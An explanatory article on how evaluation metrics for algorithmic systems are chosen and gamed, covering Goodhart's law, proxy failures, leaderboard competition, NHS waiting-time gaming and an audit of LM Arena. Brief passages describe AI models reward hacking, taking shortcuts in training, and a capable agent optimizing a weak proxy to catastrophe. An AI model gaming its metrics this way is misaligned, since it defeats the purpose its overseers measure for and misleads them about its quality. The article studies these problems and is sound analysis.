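# Metric Design and Gaming in Evaluating Algorithmic Systems

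## What does it mean to evaluate an algorithmic system with metrics?

Organisations that buy, build or regulate decision-making software usually judge it by metrics. A metric is a number computed by a fixed rule, such as the share of cases a system gets right, the time it takes per case, its cost, or how often it errs for one group of people compared with another. With metrics, an official can compare two suppliers, or notice that a service has got worse, without reading thousands of files. But when money or approval depends on a metric, people look for ways to improve it that do nothing for the goal behind it, which is known as gaming. Research on how to choose metrics, and on how they go wrong, comes from economics, psychology and education as much as from computer science.

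"Algorithmic system" is a broad term. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020) applies it to software that gathers, sorts or classifies data, or that prioritises, recommends or decides. This includes a program that checks whether someone qualifies for a benefit, a risk score that estimates whether a defendant will return for trial, and a large language model (software trained on a very large body of writing to generate text) when an officer uses it to summarise a claimant's file. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has the narrower purpose of telling federal departments when certain legal duties apply. It covers everything from fixed rules to generative AI, provided the system assists or replaces human judgment in a decision about someone's rights or interests, but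 excludes automated calculations and plain legal criteria such as a minimum age.

Evaluators can check different things in different kinds of systems. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) separates software that applies a rule officials have already written, as many welfare systems do, from software that derives its own rule from past cases. If officials wrote the rule, an evaluator can compare each output with it. The right answer to a learned prediction may not be known for years, since a lender, for example, finds out whether a borrower repays only after making the loan. Language models often have no single right output, and evaluators tend to score them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

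### Goal, proxy and metric

The goal of a tool that decides disability benefit claims, for example, is to make right and timely decisions. No database records whether a decision was right, so the department needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Appeals are an obvious candidate because a refusal that an independent tribunal overturns was probably wrong. The metric is the number the department computes from its appeal records, and the choice of rule for computing it matters more than one might expect.

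The UK's Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit that human case managers decide, is a real example. According to the official statistics in *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), tribunals overturned 65% of the initial decisions from 2021 to 2025 that they ruled on at a hearing. But claimants appealed only 7% of all 3.6 million initial decisions, and tribunals overturned 3% of the total. The 65% and the 3% could both be called "the share of decisions overturned on appeal", so the department's critics and its press office could each quote a different, correct figure. Neither figure includes the 19% of appeals in which the department changed its decision in the claimant's favour before a hearing.

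Even the definition of a hearing can change. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) records that officials now count cases withdrawn or struck out on the day of a hearing as disposals at a hearing, which they might not have done before. This enlarges the denominator of the overturn rate, so it probably lowers the rate slightly without any change in how well anyone decides claims.

The gap between the proxy and the goal is a larger problem. Nobody appeals against an award they should not have received, so appeals expose only wrongful refusals, and many people who are refused don't appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people, patients and providers appealed 11.5% of refused requests for advance approval of treatment in 2024, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers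 Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so we can't infer that four in five of all refusals were mistakes, but some of the unchallenged refusals may also have been wrong.

Appeals are also slow. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* shows that the UK's social security tribunal took an average of 37 weeks to dispose of a case in the spring of 2026. If a tool began to misjudge claims in January, a typical appeal would not reveal the errors until the autumn.

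*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) sets out the general problem with tools from the social sciences, starting with the example of a person's height. Each measurement equals the true height plus an error. The average of many measurements converges on the true height if the errors scatter evenly around zero, but not if they lean one way. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, men more often and by more, so a bigger sample of profiles would make the average more precise but still too high. Similarly, ten times as many appeal records would add no information about the claimants who never appeal.

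Their example from Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, involves monthly income, a quantity that hardly seems to need a proxy. The system measured it over a rolling one-month window that began when a person claimed. Someone paid £1,000 a month, on 30 March and then on 29 April, could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result. The system needed evaluating, even though one that only did this kind of arithmetic might well fall outside the Canadian directive.

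Careful testing can miss a system's flaws if the metric is a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe a widely used American algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs, as a proxy for their health needs. The algorithm looked fair when tested against costs, because a given score corresponded to similar spending for Black and white patients. But Black patients faced barriers to getting care, so they cost less at the same level of illness. When researchers checked the scores against more direct measures of health, they found large racial disparities that testing against costs could not have revealed. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe a similar problem in medical records, where a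 benign breast lump and a colonoscopy were among the best predictors of a later stroke. The records showed who went to the doctor and received a diagnosis, so the model had largely picked out people who use a lot of healthcare.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose reviewers re-examine 10,000 of the benefit tool's decisions using all the evidence. Their verdicts are the reference standard, the best available judgment of the right answer. The counts below are invented.

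| | Group A | Group B | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible, awarded | 850 | 650 | 1,500 |
| Eligible, denied (false negatives) | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Ineligible, awarded (false positives) | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Ineligible, denied | 3,750 | 3,950 | 7,700 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| False negative rate | 15% | 35% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 6.25% | 1.25% | 3.75% |

A "positive" here is an award, so a false positive is an award to someone who does not qualify, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who does. In a fraud detector a positive would be an accusation, so it helps to check how a supplier uses the words. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, which here is (1,500 + 7,700) / 10,000. The false negative rate is the share of eligible people who are refused, and the false positive rate is the share of ineligible people who receive an award.

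The tool was 92% accurate but refused 500 of the 2,000 people who were entitled to the money, or one in four. Its accuracy is still high because most claimants in the example do not qualify, and each one it refuses counts as a correct decision. A tool that refused everybody would be 80% accurate. Other denominators also make wrongful refusals look rare. Only about 6% of the tool's refusals were wrong (500 out of 8,200). If one in ten of the wrongly refused claimants appealed and won, tribunals would overturn 50 decisions in 10,000, or 0.5%.

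The two groups have identical accuracy and identical shares of eligible people, but an eligible person in group B is more than twice as likely to be refused. A similar disparity was behind the best-known dispute in the field, over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, a 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica found that overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but errors for Black defendants were more often scores that were too high.

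Evaluators cannot always remove such differences. Wang and colleagues point to a mathematical result about calibrated scores, meaning scores for which, say, 30% of the people rated at 30% risk go on to have the outcome. If the outcome is more common in one group than in another, a calibrated score cannot in general also give both groups the same false positive rate. Even with more data, somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more. Evaluators can at least insist on seeing the breakdown. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* criticizes American insurers' new approval statistics for being so aggregated that nobody can work out which services the insurers refuse.

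A department can track accuracy, both error rates, each group's results and waiting times on a dashboard, a set of metrics that it reports side by side and updates regularly.

### Learning, ranking and training

The same metric can serve different purposes. An analyst might compute the false negative rate to learn where the tool goes wrong. She gains nothing if the rate looks good, and she can use a bad rate to decide which files to review.

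Suppose the department ranks suppliers by their overturn rates at tribunal hearings and pays a bonus to the best. A supplier can earn the bonus by deciding claims better, but also by conceding every strong appeal just before the hearing, so that the case is never counted, or by pressing for a longer appeal form. *Building less-flawed metrics* traces the problem to the moment when a measurement becomes part of an incentive, because the measurement itself then changes. This is usually called Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. The pressure depends on the stakes, so a league table that decides a large contract creates far more of it than one that nobody reads.

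Developers also use metrics to train systems, and in this setting the measure is the target by definition. Thomas and Uminsky give the textbook description of training a neural network, which is finding values for its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that make a cost function small. The cost function is a formula that adds up the model's errors on the training cases, usually with some further terms.

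Whoever writes the formula has to decide how bad each error is. The first version of the benefit tool made 500 wrongful refusals and 300 wrongful awards. Suppose a second version makes 200 wrongful refusals and 800 wrongful awards. If every error counts as one point, the first version does better, with 800 points against 1,000, and it is also more accurate, at 92% against 90%. If a wrongful refusal counts as five points, the second version does better, with 1,800 points against 2,800. It refuses 10% of eligible people instead of 25%. A developer who trains for plain accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad and so favours the first version, perhaps without realising that this is a choice.

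Training also puts more pressure on a metric than most incentives do. A supplier's staff will think of a few ways to game it and may have scruples about some of them. A training run makes an enormous number of small adjustments and keeps those that improve the metric, whether or not they bring the system closer to the goal. The same metric can also be both a training target and an incentive, as when a supplier retrains its model to improve the figure on which its contract depends.

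### Predicting well and deciding well

Most evaluations of predictive tools use historical data. The evaluator hides the outcomes of some past cases, has the model predict them, and counts the errors. Liu and colleagues argue that this covers only part of what an organisation needs to know. In practice, an official receives the prediction and makes a decision that affects what happens to a person. The historical test compares the prediction with the recorded outcome but leaves out the official's decision.

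Earlier decisions shape the record. Wang and colleagues cite a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals tended to send those patients to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less attention would take away the treatment that produced the pattern. Other outcomes are missing from the record. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a court cannot observe whether a defendant it kept in jail would have turned up for trial. The benefits department likewise lacks outcomes for people it refused who did not appeal. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. Because of it, a test on past cases may cover only the kinds of people whom earlier officials approved or released.

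Performance can also drop when a tool moves to a new place. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Wang and colleagues report that an outside study measured an AUC of 0.63. In that study, the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

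An accurate prediction of who will do badly may not identify who would benefit from help. A school can correctly predict that a pupil will leave because her family is moving to another city, but tutoring her will not keep her there. Liu and colleagues express this distinction in the notation of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions. Y(0) is a person's outcome without help, and Y(1) is the outcome with it. A risk score estimates Y(0), while the benefit of helping is Y(1) − Y(0). No one can observe that benefit for an individual, because nobody is both helped and not helped, but researchers can estimate its average by experiment. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that an advising programme built on student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for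 school dropouts suggested little or no effect.

Officials may also ignore a tool or apply it unevenly. In an early trial, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a system that recommended programmes for jobseekers, and the caseworkers mostly disregarded it. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to take more account of a risk score when setting bail. Judges became more lenient overall, but among defendants with the same moderate score, the short-term gain in leniency was 62% larger for white defendants than for Black ones, a disparity that testing the score's accuracy would not have revealed.

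Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors, however, make a respectable case that many policy problems need only a good forecast, like the choice of whether to carry an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real application where causal questions could safely be left out. Benefit eligibility seems closer to the umbrella choice than most policy problems, because the department's decision does not affect whether a claimant meets the legal conditions today. Accuracy against a good reference standard is therefore strong evidence of how well an eligibility tool works. It is still incomplete, because caseworkers may accept the tool's refusals without checking them, and claimants may stop applying if they expect to be refused.

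It also doesn't show whether the tool is an improvement. A false negative rate of 25% would be worse than the caseworkers' rate if they wrongly refused 10% of eligible people, but better if they refused 40%. The caseworkers' rate is the human baseline, the measured performance of the people or process that a system would assist or replace. The most direct way to get a fair comparison is a parallel test, in which the tool and the caseworkers handle the same claims, or comparable claims divided between them at random, over the same period.

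## Why does a single metric fail once it becomes a target?

Goodhart's law began as a remark about inflation. Thomas and Uminsky recount that in the early 1970s, central banks in several countries set targets for monetary quantities that had moved steadily with inflation. In most cases the relationship then broke down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, concluded in 1975 that a stable pattern in the figures "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

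Campbell (1976) argued more broadly in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. If a school drills its pupils for a test, the scores become misleading, and the pupils may also get a worse education.

Most people now quote a blunter version, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Strathern with popularizing it. Strathern's example was the upper second, a good class of British degree, which does little to distinguish students once everyone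 expects them to get one. This version is easier to remember, but it omits Goodhart's "tend to" and so makes a stronger claim that is harder to defend.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once.

Regressional failure happens even if everyone is honest. Suppose a metric M equals a system's true quality G plus noise that has nothing to do with quality. Both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. A system scores 3. Quality and noise contribute equally to the spread of scores, so the best guess is that each supplied half of this one, and the system's expected true quality is 1.5. For normal distributions with mean 0, the general formula is

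E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

If the noise had a variance of 3, the same score would imply an expected quality of only 0.75.

Buyers face this problem whenever they pick a top scorer. If a department tests 20 tools that all decide 90% of claims correctly, each on its own random sample of 400 claims, the standard error of each score is 1.5 percentage points. The winner will typically score nearly 93% by luck. Its accuracy will then appear to drop to 90% in use, and the department may wrongly suspect the supplier of cutting corners. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is also fairly mild. Choosing the higher scorer still makes sense, because a system that scores 3 has a higher expected quality than one that scores 2.

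Extremal failure can do more damage. A proxy may track the goal well in ordinary cases but badly in the rare cases that score highest. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-grading software that relies on features such as sentence length and vocabulary. In ordinary essays, a wide vocabulary probably goes with better writing, but computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words also scored well.

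*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small numerical example in which a text generator can give three answers to a question.

| | Share of ordinary output | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Answer 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Answer 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In ordinary output, the proxy correlates strongly with true quality (about 0.88), but the highest-scoring of the three answers is the worst. Suppose a developer generates four answers each time and keeps the one with the highest score. Average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.84, because answer 1 usually beats answer 2. If she generates 100 answers instead, answer 3 appears among them 87% of the time and always scores highest when it does, so average quality falls to 0.47, well below the 0.74 she would get without selecting by the proxy.

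Causal failure occurs when someone raises the metric in a way that does not advance the goal. Google treated the hours people spent on YouTube as a sign that they were happy with what they found. Happy viewers may well watch more, but a recommendation system can also increase hours without making anyone happier. According to Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer whom Thomas and Uminsky cite, the system favored conspiracy theories because viewers who came to distrust other media kept watching. A similar mistake is possible with the stroke records in the previous section, since a hospital that discouraged visits would reduce recorded strokes without preventing any.

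Adversarial failure involves other people with goals of their own. Some sellers and publishers buy fake reviews, clicks and followers to rank higher in search results and recommendations. Such people can exploit any of the other three mechanisms. A fake review raises the metric without changing the product, which is a causal failure. A supplier who submits 50 near-identical versions of a tool, and lets the department pick the best, exploits regressional failure to get more chances of a lucky score.

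Sometimes the regulator creates the motive to game a metric. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which British officials paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

### Effort moves to what the metric counts

A metric can also do harm when it is perfectly accurate. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how, using a model of an employer who pays a worker to do several tasks. The employer can measure the results of some tasks well and others badly or not at all.

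A worker who finds an hour on either of two tasks equally tiring will divide her time between them only if an extra hour on each pays the same. If the employer offers a bonus for one task and cannot measure the other, she will put all her effort into the task with the bonus. On a fixed salary she might have done a reasonable amount of both, since people in the model don't mind some work. The employer may therefore do better with no bonus, even though the bonus would raise output on the measured task. The model's examples include a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

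The team that runs a benefits tool faces the same choice. Suppose it has 10 units of effort to split between speed (s) and accuracy (a), and the value to the department is 4√s + 4√a. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort on either one adds less value than the one before. The speed score is the first term, 4√s.

| Effort on speed | Effort on accuracy | Speed score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
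| 1 | 9 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| 7 | 3 | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |

An even split produces the most total value. If the department rewards only speed, the team puts everything into speed. The speed score rises by 41%, from 8.9 to 12.6, while total value falls by 29%, from 17.9 to 12.6.

Most of the damage comes from the last unit of effort that the team moves, which adds 0.6 to the speed score and removes 4.0 of accuracy. A weaker incentive that moved the team only to seven units on speed and three on accuracy would reduce the value by about 2%. If the team had started with one unit on speed and nine on accuracy, some pressure to work faster would be an improvement. The speed score is correct in every row, so auditors would find nothing wrong with it. Rewarding accuracy too would help if the department could measure it, but someone would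 then have to decide how much weight to give each score.

### Applicants who adapt and developers who tune

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification. An organisation publishes a rule for sorting people, and people change their features to suit the rule if the gain is worth the effort or expense.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with a credit score of at least 60, and approval is worth £500 to an applicant. She can raise her score with cosmetic changes, such as opening accounts she doesn't need, at £50 a point. Anyone with an honest score of 50 or more can then afford to reach 60. The lender may anticipate this and raise the cut-off to 70, which only people with an honest score of at least 60 can afford to reach. The lender is then approving the right people again, but an applicant with an honest score of 60 has to spend £500, all that approval is worth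 to her, on changes that don't make her more likely to repay. A good rule would instead encourage changes that make her a safer borrower, such as paying off a debt.

A developer who tunes a system to a benchmark is also responding to a published rule. The developer may train the model on exercises of the same type and format as the test questions. This tuning does not require contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in the model's training data.

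A lender can approve every applicant who qualifies, but *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) points out that one model can move up a leaderboard only if another moves down. The lender also decides what approval is worth, while a benchmark's designer doesn't control the customers and publicity that a high rank brings. Tuning a model to a benchmark usually makes it better at the tested task, whereas the applicant's unneeded accounts don't improve her finances. Tuning does harm because the developer neglects other work and the buyer wrongly believes that the score reflects general ability.

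### Competition on a shared leaderboard

A developer who cares only about a benchmark score has no reason to work on tasks the benchmark omits. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator doesn't know about every task that matters to society, no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee that developers will build the model that serves society best. The theorem holds even if nobody has seen the test questions.

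Competition can also draw developers towards the same capabilities. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) analyse a game in which developers divide investment among areas such as mathematics and coding, each trying to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible, net of cost. When developers turn investment into capability in the same way, there is a stable outcome in which all their models have the same strengths. When one developer is much better at improving coding ability and the other at improving mathematics, each may specialise.

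Developers with different strengths in production can still end up with similar products. In one of their numerical examples, the leaderboard gives 35% of the weight to one capability and 65% to another. The two developers have very different technologies and spend their money on different inputs, but both end up with almost the same mix of capabilities, dominated by the one with the larger weight.

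Win rates can favour an all-rounder even when users would gain more from a specialist. Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, study users who pick a model for each task but sometimes pick the worse one. For example, suppose an existing model's answers are worth 4 points at both coding and translation, and a newcomer has 10 points of quality to divide between the two. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of noisy choice, gives the following results.

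| Newcomer's quality (coding, translation) | Newcomer's win rate | Value to users over both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 73% | 9.5 |
| 10, 0 | 51% | 13.9 |

The all-rounder wins more often, but the specialist is better for users, who can use it for code and the existing model for translation. Donahue and Raghavan propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies the chance of winning by the quality of the answer. The specialist scores higher on that measure in this example. The ordinary win rate can also favour the specialist, as it would here if the existing model were worth 6 points at each task.

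Competition pushes in the other direction. Raghavan (2024) argues in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* that producers who compete for customers or attention have a reason to offer something novel.

The evidence from leaderboards is mixed. Raman and colleagues analysed ratings from LM Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers, from March 2024 to September 2026. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged. Their next flagship model gained an extra 4.8 points for every 10 points they were further behind the category leader. The gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. But developers' relative strengths were hardly more alike than in randomly shuffled data, and some advantages lasted throughout the period.

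This is evidence against the idea that leaderboards have made models interchangeable. It is weaker evidence about where the whole industry is heading, because the method subtracts each category's average and so would miss a change that every developer made at the same rate, such as moving investment from creative writing to coding. Raman and colleagues also caution that their data cannot show that leaderboards caused the patterns.

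Chen and colleagues model developers competing for rank on a benchmark. Each developer knows the underlying quality of its system and can raise its score with benchmark-specific training. They assume that a stronger model keeps its advantage in training as the target score rises. If the competition reaches an equilibrium, the models are ranked by quality and no developer is tuning to the benchmark. The developer in last place gains nothing from tuning that doesn't raise its rank, so it stops. The developer above it can then stop without losing its place, and so on up the ranking.

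But once everyone has stopped, somebody may be able to overtake the model just above with little effort. If the reward outweighs the effort, the race begins again and no stable outcome exists. The risk is greatest when scores are close together, as happens when a test is too easy or too hard for all the models. The likely result is endless effort spent on small advantages, with a ranking that may be wrong at any given moment.

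Chen and colleagues show that a designer can stop the race by giving every model the same benchmark-specific training before scoring it. They estimated the effect with five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of language models, on a test of interpreting pronouns. Without shared training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, a developer would have needed another 384,668 to change it. The larger number extrapolates far beyond the 3,000 steps they ran, so it is very uncertain, but an increase is plausible because repeated practice brings ever smaller gains.

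### When a target does no harm

Several recent papers cover what happens to the goal as someone pushes a metric higher. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the metric and the goal. The effect on the goal depends largely on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large errors occur. Adult heights have a light tail because nobody is ten times as tall as average, while personal fortunes have a heavy tail because some people are thousands of times richer than average.

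Targeting a metric is harmless in the simplest light-tailed case. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that if the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more, the expected goal keeps rising with the metric without limit. They call this benign, even though the correlation between metric and goal shrinks towards zero among the very top scorers. The metric can therefore become poor at telling excellent systems apart without anyone corrupting it, much as Strathern's upper second no longer separates students, but choosing higher scorers still raises the expected goal.

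When a metric has rare but enormous errors, selecting more strictly on it can produce worse results. Suppose the true quality of systems is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and scores are usually within a point of it. One system in 1,000 triggers a bug in the scoring program that adds 100 points. A buyer who chooses from the top 10% of scores gets an average quality above 9, but one who chooses from the top 0.1% gets only systems that triggered the bug, with an average quality of 5, no better than a random pick. If poor systems trigger the bug more often than good ones, choosing from the top 0.1% is worse than choosing at random.

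El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this to derive a rough limit on how selective to be. When large errors are common, a metric with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal may justify narrowing the choice only to about the top half. A correlation of 0.99 supports choosing from the top 14%, and choosing from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Their formula for normally distributed errors allows far stricter selection. At a correlation of 0.99, the metric stays informative until the buyer is selecting about one system in 50 billion.

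The outcome depends on where the errors occur as well as on how heavy their tail is. Majka and El-Mhamdi also analyse a case in which the largest errors occur where quality is lowest. Raising the metric then drives the goal down to its minimum, and does so faster when the errors have a lighter tail.

The effect of optimizing a proxy also depends on how much pressure is applied. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, as pressure increases, true quality either only rises, only falls, or rises to a single peak and then falls. A numerical example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the last two patterns. With one proxy, stricter selection raised true quality from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then lowered it towards 0.10. With another, which overrated an output that was already common, quality fell from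 the start.

A more capable optimiser can push further past the turning point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that an agent whose proxy conveys only modest information about the true goal can improve on the status quo if its capabilities are sufficiently limited, but would cause a catastrophe if it were sufficiently capable.

Strathern's sentence is false if it means that every target corrupts its measure. A metric whose errors are normally distributed stays useful however hard people optimize for it. A metric can also match its goal exactly. If a department checks a benefits calculator against the legal formula for every possible input, the developer can raise the score only by getting more calculations right. Goodhart's "tend to" is easier to support, because most metrics in public services are proxies whose errors nobody has studied.

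An evaluator seldom knows in advance whether a particular target is safe. The dangerous errors are rare in ordinary data, so a high correlation there is little reassurance, as the three-answer example showed. She can look for these errors by having reviewers judge a sample of the highest-scoring cases against the reference standard each time the department tightens the target. If scores keep rising while the reviewers' verdicts get worse, the department has pushed the target too far.

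## How have evaluation metrics been gamed in practice?

The best-documented cases of gaming involve health-service staff who reported their own waiting times, companies that submitted AI models to public rankings, and AI models that took shortcuts in training. The strength of the evidence varies. An auditor can show gaming by checking a record against the original log and finding an altered time. An odd pattern in the totals supports an inference, sometimes a strong one. In some of the AI cases, outsiders have evidence only of a motive and an opportunity, which doesn't prove gaming.

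### Hospital and ambulance staff

In 2001 the Department of Health in England began publishing an annual star rating for each health-service organisation, or trust. The rating was a composite score, which combined about 50 kinds of targets into a single number. Managers of badly rated trusts faced public embarrassment and a higher risk of losing their jobs. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) looks at how trusts responded up to 2004.

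The reported figures improved. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening (category A) calls within eight minutes, but some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. The target began to count towards star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

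The Commission for Health Improvement, an inspectorate, examined the ambulance services' recorded response times. In unaltered records, the number of responses should tail off unevenly as the minutes pass, without a sudden jump, but some services had a spike at eight minutes. Bevan and Hood read this as a strong sign that staff had recorded responses of between eight and nine minutes as less than eight. The commission found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance trusts.

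Altering a few records can be enough to meet a target. Suppose a service reaches 720 of 1,000 urgent calls within eight minutes and another 60 in the minute after that. If staff change 30 of those 60 times to eight minutes or less, the service goes from 72% to 75% and meets its target, but no patient gets help sooner.

The bunching strongly suggests that recorded times were altered. Crews who hurried to beat the limit might also have caused some of it, but hurrying would probably have spread the extra arrivals over several minutes instead of concentrating them in one. The chart alone cannot show which records are false, who changed them, or how often.

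The definitions were also loose enough to exploit. Services classed anything from under 10% to over 50% of their emergency calls as category A, and the rules were ambiguous about when the clock started. Some of that variation may not have been deliberate, but it still meant that some people in urgent need got a lower priority than less serious cases in category A.

The evidence from hospital waiting lists is more direct, because auditors examined the records. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff made some of the adjustments by following established but incorrect procedures, while other adjustments looked deliberate. In 2002 the Audit Commission spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three, so treating every error as gaming would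 have overstated the evidence for it.

Staff could also meet a target without falsifying anything. According to surveys by the British Medical Association, hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring emergency waits. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of arrival. Another target required hospitals to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

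In the worst example Bevan and Hood give, an eye clinic met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and the true number was probably higher. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort. An audit of the waiting times for new patients would have found them correct.

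Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how far gaming offset the genuine gains, because the government never systematically audited the reported figures. In 2004–05 the official share of emergency patients seen within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been seen that quickly. The National Audit Office, however, found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

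Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they can be compared with England. In March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, while the shares in the other three countries were 10%, 16% and 22%. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* finds that England met the eight-minute target and the other countries missed it by large margins. Bevan (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, argued that the targets had brought real improvements in care. The comparison is good evidence that the ratings changed behaviour but weaker evidence that they improved care, because pressure from the ratings could produce both faster ambulances and more altered records.

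Ambulance response times could mislead even when they were accurate. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* points out that the clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived, even if it was a motorbike and the patient needed to go to hospital. One in four patients who needed hospital treatment then waited further, and the metric did not count that time.

### Companies on a public leaderboard

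AI developers have a similar reason to look good on LM Arena, the site where users vote between two models' answers. It became the most influential ranking of language models under its earlier name, Chatbot Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited it in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose own models competed on the site. They disclosed this and said that the experience of submitting models had prompted the study.

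Singh and colleagues' main finding is that the site let some developers privately test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and leave the unwanted scores unpublished. They traced 27 such versions to Meta in the run-up to its April 2025 release of Llama 4, and ten to Google. They found none from academic laboratories, and suspect that only certain developers knew about the option.

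A developer that publishes only the best of several scores benefits from luck, a case of regressional failure. If the versions really differ, the developer also learns which one the site's voters prefer. That is a reasonable way to choose a product, but a rival that can submit only one version doesn't get the same chance.

To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

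These are single trials with wide margins of error, about 20 points either way for the identical copies. If those are 95% margins, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points by chance alone. That is enough to move a model up several places where scores are close, but not enough to make a mediocre model the leader.

The study's larger estimates come from a simulation and are less reliable. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. A critique, *Feedback on Figure 7*, calls the simulation incorrect and says the true effect is about a tenth as large. It reports negligible differences between the scores of 50 identical submissions. The disagreement is partly about what to simulate, because only luck could separate identical submissions, whereas the versions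 in the original simulation also differed in quality. When versions differ in quality, the gain depends mostly on how different a developer can make them, which neither simulation can establish.

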